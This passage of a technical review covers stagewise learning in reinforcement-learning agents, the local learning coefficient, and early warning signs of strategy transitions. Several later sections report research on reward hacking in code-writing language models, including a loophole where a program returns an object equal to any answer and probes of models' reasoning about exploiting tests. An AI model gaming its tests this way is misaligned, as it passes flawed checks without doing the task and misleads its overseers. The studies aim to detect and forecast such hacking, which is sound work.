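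Elliott and colleagues dated the transitions by measuring how far the mouse's action probabilities were from those that define each stage. They assigned a checkpoint to a stage if this distance was below 15% of its maximum. Varying the cut-off between 8% and 16% changed the interval between the corner and cheese stages by at most 25%, but the interval between the wandering and corner stages by up to 43%. The paper does not give the width of the transitions.

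### What the local learning coefficient measures

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how precisely a network's parameters must be set for it to perform as well as it does. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes it as the effective number of directions in parameter space that the data constrain. The mouse's solution is complex if almost any small change to the parameters makes the mouse play worse, and simple if many changes make no difference, however many parameters the network has.

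The exact definition of λ is based on the volume of parameter settings that are near a checkpoint and have regret less than ε above the checkpoint's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 10 times smaller if λ = 1/2, and 10,000 times smaller if λ = 2.

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives two small examples. With one parameter w and loss w², the values with a loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With two parameters and loss a²b², the settings with zero loss form two crossing lines, because only one parameter has to be zero. λ is still 1/2, although the volume gains a logarithmic factor. The second parameter does not add to the complexity because the data do not constrain both parameters at once.

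Nobody can calculate this volume for a large network, so Elliott and colleagues estimated λ by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they repeatedly disturbed the parameters at random while pulling them towards low regret and back towards the checkpoint. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average regret of the disturbed networks − regret of the checkpoint),

where nβ is a constant that they set to 1,000. An estimate of 126 therefore means that the disturbances raised regret by 0.126 on average.

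*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the estimator recovered the known theoretical values in deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, with up to 100 million parameters. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues have already used changes in the LLC to divide the training of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, into stages (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024). Most of these stages coincided with clear changes in both internal structure and behaviour.

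But Ji and colleagues found that in a language model with a billion parameters, the usual settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. The estimate then no longer describes the region right around the checkpoint.

### When a more complex policy wins

The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which describes Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A Bayesian learner gives a weight to every possible parameter setting and updates the weights as data arrive. Here, the data are n games, and a setting with regret G has a weight proportional to exp(−nG).

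The total weight near a policy depends on its regret and on how many nearby settings are almost as good. A setting keeps most of its weight as long as its extra regret is below about 1/n, and by the definition of λ, the volume of such settings is about n^(−λ). Their total weight is therefore about exp(−nG) × n^(−λ). The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this weight:

F = nG + λ log n.

The learner favours the policy with the lowest F. The nG term penalises regret and the λ log n term penalises complexity. This formula was already known to hold for learning from fixed examples, and Elliott and colleagues proved that it also holds for reinforcement learning under certain conditions. The extension was not obvious, because an agent's own actions determine which data it sees.

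Now compare a simple policy, with regret G₁ and complexity λ₁, to a more complex one with lower regret G₂ and higher complexity λ₂. Their free energies are equal when

n(G₁ − G₂) = (λ₂ − λ₁) log n.

If δG is the difference in regret and δλ the difference in complexity, the switch comes at the number of games n* for which

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

Below n*, the learner favors the simple policy even though it has higher regret. The switch to the more complex policy happens earlier if it reduces regret more, and later if it adds more complexity.

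Elliott and colleagues measured mean LLCs of 28.4 in the wandering stage and 126.2 in the corner stage. If we assume, for illustration, a regret gap of 0.05, the ratio is 97.8/0.05, or about 1,955, which gives an n* of about 19,300 games. The simple policy is still ahead by odds of several hundred thousand to one at 19,000 games, but the complex one is ahead by about 12,000 to one at 19,500. The odds go from ten to one in favour of the simple policy to ten to one against it in about 100 games, or 0.5% of n*. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch very abruptly when only the amount of data changes.

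### The LLC in 25 runs

Elliott and colleagues trained 25 mice with different seeds and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each stage. The table also gives the regret of a mouse that follows each policy exactly, which can be worked out from the rules of the game:

| Stage | Regret | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Corner | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
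| Cheese | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each transition while regret fell, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases". The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout training, so the LLC does not just measure their size.

The researchers plotted regret and LLC for every run. At the spacing of their checkpoints, the two changed together, and the researchers do not report that either began to change first. A finer comparison would take a lot of computing time, because estimating the LLC at one checkpoint took about five hours on a graphics processor, while an entire training run took roughly three.

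The LLC may have risen partly because the mouse played better. A perfect mouse earns an average reward of 0.86, all of which it can lose when its parameters are disturbed, whereas a wandering mouse earns only 0.35. The same disturbance might therefore produce a higher estimate in the cheese stage. The disturbances were not small, since an LLC of 329 means that they lowered the mouse's reward by 0.33, almost enough to make it as bad as a mouse in the corner stage.

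The best answer to this objection is a test in which Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC using only games with the cheese in the corner. Mice in the corner and cheese stages both play these games perfectly, so they have the same amount of reward to lose. In an earlier version of the study, with slightly different settings, the mean LLC on these games still rose from 103 in the corner stage to 246 in the cheese stage. The estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 149 in the cheese stage. In the current version, the transition often appears as a spike or a change of slope instead of a clean step.

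A researcher who watched only corner games would see the same perfect play before and after the transition, but could sometimes detect from the LLC that the network had changed. The change did affect behaviour in the other games, where the mouse had started to play differently.

Late in training, during the second half of the cheese stage, the LLC gradually fell while the policy and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think that training was producing simpler representations of the same policy. If so, this comes closer to a network reorganising a skill it has already acquired.

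The LLC may fall simply because the mouse becomes more certain of its moves, even if the network still computes them in the same way. When the probability of the right move is close to 1, small changes to the weights barely affect it, so the regret around the checkpoint is flatter and the LLC is lower. The steady growth of the weights would fit this explanation, since larger weights often make a network's choices more extreme. To check, one could rescale the outputs of an early and a late checkpoint until both are equally certain, then estimate the LLC again.

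### Can the formula explain the stages?

Of the 25 mice, 23 went through all three stages, but the researchers had chosen the settings to make this as common as possible. In other settings, with 14 or 15 seeds each, some or all of the mice went straight from wandering to seeking the cheese. With a discount factor of 0.99 and random cheese in 60% or 70% of games, no mouse went through the corner stage.

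The free energy formula allows a Bayesian learner to skip the corner stage. The learner does so if the cheese policy becomes better than wandering before the corner policy does. This happens when moving from wandering to the corner policy adds more complexity per unit of regret removed than moving from the corner policy to the cheese policy.

In the table, for the main set of runs, going from wandering to the corner policy lowers regret by 0.14 and raises the LLC by 98, or about 700 per unit of regret. Going from the corner policy to the cheese policy lowers regret by 0.37 and raises the LLC by 203, or about 540 per unit of regret. A Bayesian learner would therefore skip the corner policy and switch from wandering directly to the cheese policy after about 5,000 games, but most runs did not skip it. In a statistical test on the 23 three-stage runs, Elliott and colleagues also found that the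 LLC rose significantly more per unit of reward at the first transition than at the second. They used the test for another purpose, to show that the LLC is not simply a linear function of regret.

This does not refute the theory, because the LLC estimates behind the result are not very stable. In the earlier version, the mean LLCs were 31, 107 and 562. With those values, the second improvement requires a larger increase in the LLC than the first, and the formula correctly predicts a corner stage. So the LLC estimates reliably rank the three stages by complexity, but they are not yet precise enough to predict which stages will appear.

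The formula also cannot predict the time of a transition in actual training. Elliott and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the number of parameter updates before the switch from wandering to the corner stage:

updates = −180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

where α is the share of games with random cheese. For the main runs this gives about 990 updates, or 12% of training. Each update used 9,600 games played in parallel, so the mouse had gone through roughly 9.5 million games. The supposed regret gap of 0.05 gave an n* of 19,300 games, which is only about two updates, and the actual gap of 0.14 would bring the switch even earlier.

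The fitted equation accounts for 99.3% of the variation, and its largest error is 9.1%. But it has three adjustable coefficients, and the paper reports no test on settings left out of the fit. The equation also uses no measurements from inside the network, so it shows that the timing is regular but not that such measurements could reveal the timing.

The effect of α is also surprising, because raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 delays the switch by about 140 updates in the fitted equation. More games with random cheese make the corner policy a bigger improvement over wandering, because a wandering mouse rarely hits cheese in a random cell. The formula would therefore predict an earlier switch if the LLCs stayed the same. The mixture of games may have changed the LLCs, but the regret gap alone clearly does not determine the timing.

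### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

These mismatches are less surprising given how differently the two kinds of learner work. A Bayesian learner compares all parameter settings at once and can shift probability to a distant region as soon as that region becomes better. Gradient training moves one set of parameters in small steps, so it may stay with a poor policy because it has not yet reached a better one.

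Elliott and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They address which policies Bayesian learning favours, but leave open how that relates to gradient training. They regard the similar sequence of stages in theory and experiment as a sign that the theory captures something important, but not as a complete explanation. Levine also lists it as an open question whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent finds.

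Gradient training can produce plateaus and jumps on its own, without any trade-off between regret and complexity. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks simple enough to analyse exactly. In a two-layer network, the learned amount w of one component of the task grows according to

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w,

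where s is the component's full size. Growth is slow while w is tiny because the rate is proportional to w. With s = 1 and a starting value of 0.001, w reaches half its final size after 3.5 units of time. With a starting value of one millionth, it takes 6.9 units. In both cases, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.2 units. The plateau can therefore be made longer just by starting with smaller weights, while the jump stays equally fast. Larger components grow sooner, which gives a series of stages.

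In these networks, the plateaus occur near saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. The LLC is defined at minima, where no small change lowers the loss. If the wandering and corner stages are saddles, the estimator still returns a number, but the theory no longer guarantees what it means. This is a real possibility because training eventually leaves these stages. Corlouer and colleagues add that the random noise in gradient training differs from the noise that would make it equivalent to Bayesian learning. Unlike a Bayesian learner, gradient training can get stuck along directions in which the loss hardly changes.

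### What changes when there is an opponent

The mouse's regret function stays the same throughout training, so its policies have a fixed order from worst to best. In hide-and-seek, the regret of a seeker's policy depends on how the hiders play, because using ramps helps seekers little until hiders often build forts.

A learning opponent can therefore cause the agent to switch policies without more data. In the earlier illustration, with an LLC difference of 97.8 and a regret gap of 0.05, a Bayesian learner with 10,000 games still prefers the simple policy. If the opponent then changes so that the gap exceeds 0.09, the learner immediately prefers the complex policy.

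The opponent can also change the complexity of a policy, because it affects which situations the agent meets. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) notes that changing the data changes the LLC at each minimum, and uses this to steer training from one solution towards another. A learning opponent has a similar effect, though not by design. The formula could then still describe the agent's preference at a given moment, but neither δλ nor δG would stay constant long enough to give a single n*. The formula also does not cover jumps caused by the game's dynamics, such as those in the coordination game when the exploration rate crossed a critical value.

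The proof also assumes that no possible game earns more than the best policy's average from the same starting position. This holds for the mouse because its moves always have the same effect, but many games violate it. Against an opponent who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, for example, every policy averages 0 but earns 1 in a third of its games. Elliott and colleagues say that going beyond this assumption will require new techniques.

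Freezing the opponent would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could take several seeker checkpoints from around the start of ramp use and estimate the LLC of each against the same fort-building hiders. The regret function would then be the same for every checkpoint, so a rise in the LLC would have to come from changes in the seekers' network. Repeating the estimates against hiders saved before they first built forts would show how much of the seekers' measured complexity depends on their opponents.

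## Whether a coming transition can be read from the network beforehand

In the gridworld, the LLC rose while the mouse was changing its policy, and Elliott and colleagues matched each rise to a transition they had already dated from behaviour. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all the evidence of internal changes leading to changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way. Researchers take a finished network, work out which internal structure supports a skill, and look for that structure in earlier checkpoints. This can explain a transition, but to forecast one, they would have to recognise the signal without knowing what the network will learn, or whether it will learn anything new.

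### What a forecast has to report

A forecast can use only the checkpoints saved so far. Researchers have to define the transition beforehand and fix the signal level that counts as an alarm. They can choose that level on some seeds but must test it on others. They then report how many transitions the alarm preceded, how often it went off when no transition followed, and how long before the transition it went off.

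Because training curves are noisy, even the date of a transition is open to dispute. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the onset of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers set 12 pairs of thresholds in advance. Each pair had one threshold for the gap between the flawed score and a clean one, and another for how common the exploit was. For each pair, they found the first step at which both smoothed curves passed their thresholds, and they took the step that came up most often as the onset. Five of the researchers also checked in a blinded audit whether the exploit was visible around those dates.

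Because transitions are rare, even a modest false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Suppose a run has 100 windows, three of which contain a transition. A detector that catches 90% of transitions and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other windows will produce 2.7 correct alarms and 9.7 false ones on average, so only 22% of its alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 2.8%. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right in 97% of windows.

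### From progress measures to scored forecasts

The search for internal warning signs began mainly in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. A progress measure is a number calculated from a network's internals that changes continuously while a mechanism forms. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to a 2023 study of grokking by Nanda and colleagues, whose networks learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after division. The researchers could track how the general solution grew during the plateau only because they had first worked out that the finished network used trigonometric identities.

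Researchers later looked for signals that can be used without knowing the mechanism. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. In two language-like tasks, the defect rose before accuracy did at every learning rate tested. In one of them, the time to grokking grew as the 1.18th power of the time at which the defect rose, so when the defect rose ten times later, grokking came about 15 times later. The fit uses 11 runs that all ended in grokking, so it cannot show how often the defect rises without grokking.

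In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and forecast when each would learn to continue repeated sequences. The induction heads that do this depend on an earlier component, the previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe predicted that the ability was coming when the score for a previous-token head reached a set level.

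The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of training, and the alarms came in almost the same order as the models acquired the skill (rank correlation 0.977). A threshold on the training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, by which point the change was already under way. A high correlation alone is therefore weak evidence that a signal gives useful warning.

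Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to set a rule that turned each alarm into a forecast window about 300 steps wide. The windows contained the transition in all 15 remaining runs. All 30 transitions fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecaster with no internal signal could have named a window of 1,750 steps, about six times as wide. With the rule unchanged, the windows contained the transition in all 10 runs with a different network and text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

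To count false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn the skill, for example because their text contained no repetition, and the alarm did not go off. Howe then designed a language in which previous-token heads were useful for something else, and the alarm went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in the project's 33 runs in which the model could not learn the skill. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9% per run.

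The lead time also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.3 times as long, so a fixed forecast of "975 steps from now" would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm instead came at a fairly constant 84% of the time to the transition, which gives the rule

t_transition ≈ 1.19 × t_alarm.

For an alarm at step 10,000, the rule would predict a transition at about step 11,900. A range around the rule's predictions then contained the actual transition in all five runs at a new learning rate.

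Howe's study therefore meets the criteria for one skill in small supervised models. Howe knew from earlier research which component to watch, but no one has identified a comparable component for ramp use or box surfing.

### Knowledge that comes before its use

In games, the nearest equivalent is a prerequisite concept, which is knowledge the agent needs to carry out a strategy reliably. AlphaZero, for instance, began to learn about material more than 20,000 steps before its opening moves changed.

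A relevant representation may give no advance warning of a change in behavior. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle, using checkpoints taken every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. Probes for the agent's planned moves improved at the same time as its ability to benefit from extra time to think.

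A prerequisite for good performance can also be in place from the start. McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up an object. They concluded that a network has to organise its representation of the scene before it can choose good actions. When the agents received compressed images from a pretrained network, however, even an untrained policy network already placed situations with similar rewards close together, so a warning based on this organisation would have come before training began. These agents still needed about 10,000 episodes to succeed almost every time, and they reached a success rate of only about 40% when the object's position varied.

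The most detailed activation-based study in reinforcement learning is *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026). They trained language models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that counted as equal to any correct answer. They looked for three abilities in the models: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and reasoning about how to exploit the tests.

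For each of the three abilities, Beigi and colleagues averaged the activations for examples where the model showed a lot of that ability, then subtracted the average for examples where it showed little. The resulting directions revealed the abilities at about steps 22, 43 and 96, before sustained reward hacking (at least 25% of answers in two successive evaluations) began at about step 164. But they had calculated the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, so nobody could have used them at step 96. A fair test would apply directions from completed runs to new seeds.

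Their other measure does not need a later checkpoint. They showed the model fixed examples of hacks, asked it about them, and counted how often its answers showed all three abilities. This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, those with a high score reached a hacking rate of 37% within 20 steps, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The score therefore adds information beyond the current hacking rate. However, Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and did not test it as a fixed warning threshold on separate runs.

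One of their experiments also shows how such an alarm could fail. At about step 180, they switched to a reward without loopholes. This cut the hacking rate from 40% to 3%, because the reward determined when the model hacked. But the score measured how ready the model was to hack and stayed near 0.73, so the alarm would have stayed on throughout. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

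### Partial signs in action probabilities

A new strategy may appear as a small shift in the policy's probabilities before it becomes common in play, much as the score of the correct move in Hex rose before the agent chose it. *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) examined such shifts in a group of 100 agents that shared one policy.

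Each agent held a possible solution to a puzzle, a string of 15 zeros and ones with a payoff between 0 and 100. In every round, it saw the solutions and payoffs of three randomly chosen others, and the policy gave the probability of a 1 at each position of the agent's next solution. Ha and Jeong also tested the policy outside the group on fixed sets of solutions while varying the payoffs, which made its outputs comparable across training.

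At first, the agents chose at random. After about 1,500 epochs (rounds of training), they began to copy the most common solution, and at about 2,500 they switched to copying the best one. After 3,000, they learned to copy the best solution only if it beat their own, and to search at random otherwise.

At epoch 2,700, the policy sometimes copied the second-best solution. Ha and Jeong consider this a plausible intermediate step for agents that are learning to copy according to payoff. This behavior appeared after the switch had begun, so it could have helped an observer see where the policy was heading, but not predict the switch. The researchers spotted it in a film of a single training run, without a rule fixed in advance.

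Ha and Jeong's harder version of the puzzle is more useful for forecasting. Agents in that version were still choosing at random after nearly 4,500 epochs. Agents that first practised on an easier version learned the full strategy, even if they moved to the harder one after only 1,000 epochs, when they had just discovered copying. Ha and Jeong infer that copying was the only real barrier. If so, an observer who finds no sign of copying can predict that the later strategies are not imminent, which is easier than predicting when they will appear.

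### Changes in entropy

Entropy measures how undecided a policy is. For a choice between 0 and 1, with probability p of a 1, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a choice between two options is 1 bit when each has a probability of 50%, and 0.08 bits when one has a probability of 99%. In Ha and Jeong's experiment, entropy fell sharply when the agents began to copy and rose again when, in some situations, they returned to random search. Their average payoff rose throughout, so entropy showed a change that the payoff did not. But entropy changed together with the strategy, so it gave no advance warning.

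In *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, Li, Im and Li (2026) trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Entropy fell while the agents learned the correct format for their actions, then rose sharply and subsided in repeated cycles. When entropy rose, the agents repeated sentences more often and chose product features that were not on the page.

Li and colleagues attribute the eruptions to interference between successful and failed attempts. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt j gets an advantage Aⱼ, which is positive if it did better than the group's average. Let cⱼ measure how strongly an update that makes attempt j more likely also raises the likelihood of the group on average. Apart from the learning rate, the group's average log-likelihood then changes at the rate

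Σ Aⱼcⱼ.

Suppose two attempts succeed, with A = 1 and c = 1, and two fail, with A = −1 and c = 3. The sum of A × c is −4, so the update makes the group less likely overall, because suppressing the failures also suppresses the successes. This happens more easily when the attempts have similar internal representations. If previously likely attempts lose probability, the policy's entropy rises and the agent makes more varied attempts. Interference then weakens, and entropy falls until the attempts become similar again.

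In one shopping agent, failed attempts interfered more strongly just before an eruption than just after it. Training the network to keep the representations of successful and failed attempts apart also reduced the eruptions, which supports the proposed cause. Neither result shows how far ahead an eruption could be predicted. The sum describes the effect of the current update, so it would give early warning only if it drifted towards zero well before turning negative. Li and colleagues explain and reduce the cycles, but their main results do not include a test of a fixed-threshold alarm. An eruption is also a disturbance in learning and may not lead to a new strategy.

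Other work on language models treats low entropy as the warning sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It recommends watching for a steady fall in entropy from about 0.4 to below 0.05, and for rewards that stop varying between attempts. *RAGEN* (2025) also found that entropy and the spread of rewards often became unstable before performance fell. In one of its puzzle runs, however, the average reward and its spread collapsed together near step 10.

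Entropy can therefore fall during either a useful discovery or a collapse, and rise during either better exploration or an eruption. It may help researchers detect that a policy is changing, but they need another measure to determine what it is changing into.

### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This could happen in the coordination game used earlier to illustrate catastrophe theory, in which two agents keep choosing the worse option, B, until the exploration rate δ reaches about 0.73. Let p be the probability that each agent chooses A. In the continuous-time version of their learning rule, a small disturbance that shifts both agents in the same direction shrinks at the rate

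k = δ − 5p(1 − p),

and falls to about 37% of its size in 1/k units of time:

| Exploration rate δ | Probability of choosing A | Recovery time 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.1% | 3.4 |
| 0.70 | 12% | 5.4 |
| 0.71 | 13% | 6.9 |
| 0.72 | 15% | 11 |
| 0.725 | 17% | 36 |

The signal becomes very strong, but it comes late. The recovery time doubles only when δ has covered about 96% of the distance from 0.30 to the tipping point, so a researcher who measured recovery at a few widely spaced checkpoints could easily miss the signal.

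The signal also requires the old strategy to become gradually less stable. There is little reason to expect this when the change depends on a lucky discovery, as the seekers' switch to box surfing probably did. Their recovery from small disturbances might not have changed before the discovery.

Slower recovery may not give a useful warning of a transition. Outside machine learning, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slower recovery was of no practical use for predicting the collapse of honey bee colonies. In language models, *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) found slowing at the same stage of training as the transition, around step 100. That study measured how long generated text took to settle into a stable pattern, not how quickly a network recovers during training.

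A direct test would be to add the same small amount of noise to a policy's parameters at successive checkpoints, continue training against a frozen opponent, and time how long the policy takes to return to its previous behaviour.

### Forecasting from behaviour alone

Researchers may be able to forecast a transition without looking inside the network. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted when reward hacking would take over in language models that learn to write code. They described each programming problem by the probabilities that the model would produce a correct answer, a hack, or anything else. They trained a simulator on earlier runs to predict how each outcome changes these probabilities, for the same problem and for others. They could then simulate a new run without training the actual model.

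Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then used it to predict the first step at which at least half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers would be hacks, under eight new combinations of training settings with ten seeds each. The median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted order of the eight combinations had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order. Estimates from five actual runs of each combination were less accurate, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

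The initial rate of hacking was a poor predictor of the timing, since some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach 50%. The order of the training problems and the number of attempts at each one also affected it.

This is a forecast in reinforcement learning, with results on new runs, but it does not use the network's activations. It predicts when a transition will happen but does not measure a false-alarm rate. The simulator also requires researchers to define the behaviour in advance. OpenAI's team did not expect box surfing, so they could not have included it as a category.

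### When the trigger lies in another network

No published experiment with several learning agents appears to meet the criteria for forecasting a strategy transition from the network. Forecasting is harder in this setting than with a single learning agent, because the event that makes a new strategy worthwhile may happen in an opponent's network.

In hide-and-seek, the hiders gain nothing by locking the ramps until the seekers use them. Suppose that locking the ramps lowers the hiders' score by an average of 4 points per game, because it leaves less time to build the fort, and that a seeker who climbs in lowers it by 100. Locking then raises their average score only if it keeps seekers out in more than 4% of games. Below that level, training discourages this defence. The hiders' network need not contain any sign of it, so even a perfect method for reading that network could fail to predict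 the change in strategy.

The seekers would be a better place than the hiders to look for early signs of ramp defence. Ramp defence appeared about ten million episodes after ramp use, so the seekers' first successful climbs could have served as a warning. To look for a signal inside the networks, researchers would need the variant in which the two teams have separate parameters, so that they don't confuse what one team has learned with what the other has.

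A conditional forecast may be more realistic, for example that the hiders will defend against ramps within a certain number of episodes if the seekers start using them. Beigi and colleagues observed a similar sequence when they changed the reward to close two of the three loopholes in their tests. After the change, the model's internal reasoning about the remaining loophole increased 12 to 17 steps before it exploited that loophole more often.

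Measuring both teams could also reduce false alarms. One signal might show that the seekers are close to using ramps, and another that the hiders can move and lock objects well enough to respond. If each signal detects 90% of transitions and gives a false alarm in 10% of windows without one, and their errors are independent, requiring both signals would detect 81% of transitions and reduce the false alarm rate to 1%. With three transitions in 100 windows, 71% of alarms would then be correct, compared with 22% for one signal alone. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the two teams learn from the same games and their signals' errors may be correlated.

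*An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a framework for such joint measurements. It treats each agent's parameter updates as a dynamical system coupled to the other agents and the environment, and uses this framing to analyse regime changes in several games.

Researchers could locate the trigger with what Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, which repeats training from one checkpoint while varying a single factor. They could take hiders from just before they learned ramp defence and train one copy against the seekers frozen at that moment and another against seekers from slightly later. If only the second copy learned the defence, the trigger would lie in the seekers' later development. If both learned it equally fast, the existing seekers would provide enough incentive, and the hiders' own network would be a more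 promising place to look for a signal.

Repeating each fork with different random choices would also show how precise any forecast could be. In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), language models learned from rewards based on their own assessment of their answers. Above a critical number of training problems, they ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Near that number, some runs collapsed this way and others did not, although they differed only in the random sampling of answers. Each run's outcome was settled early in training. A measurement taken after that point might predict the collapse well in advance, but an earlier one could give only a probability.
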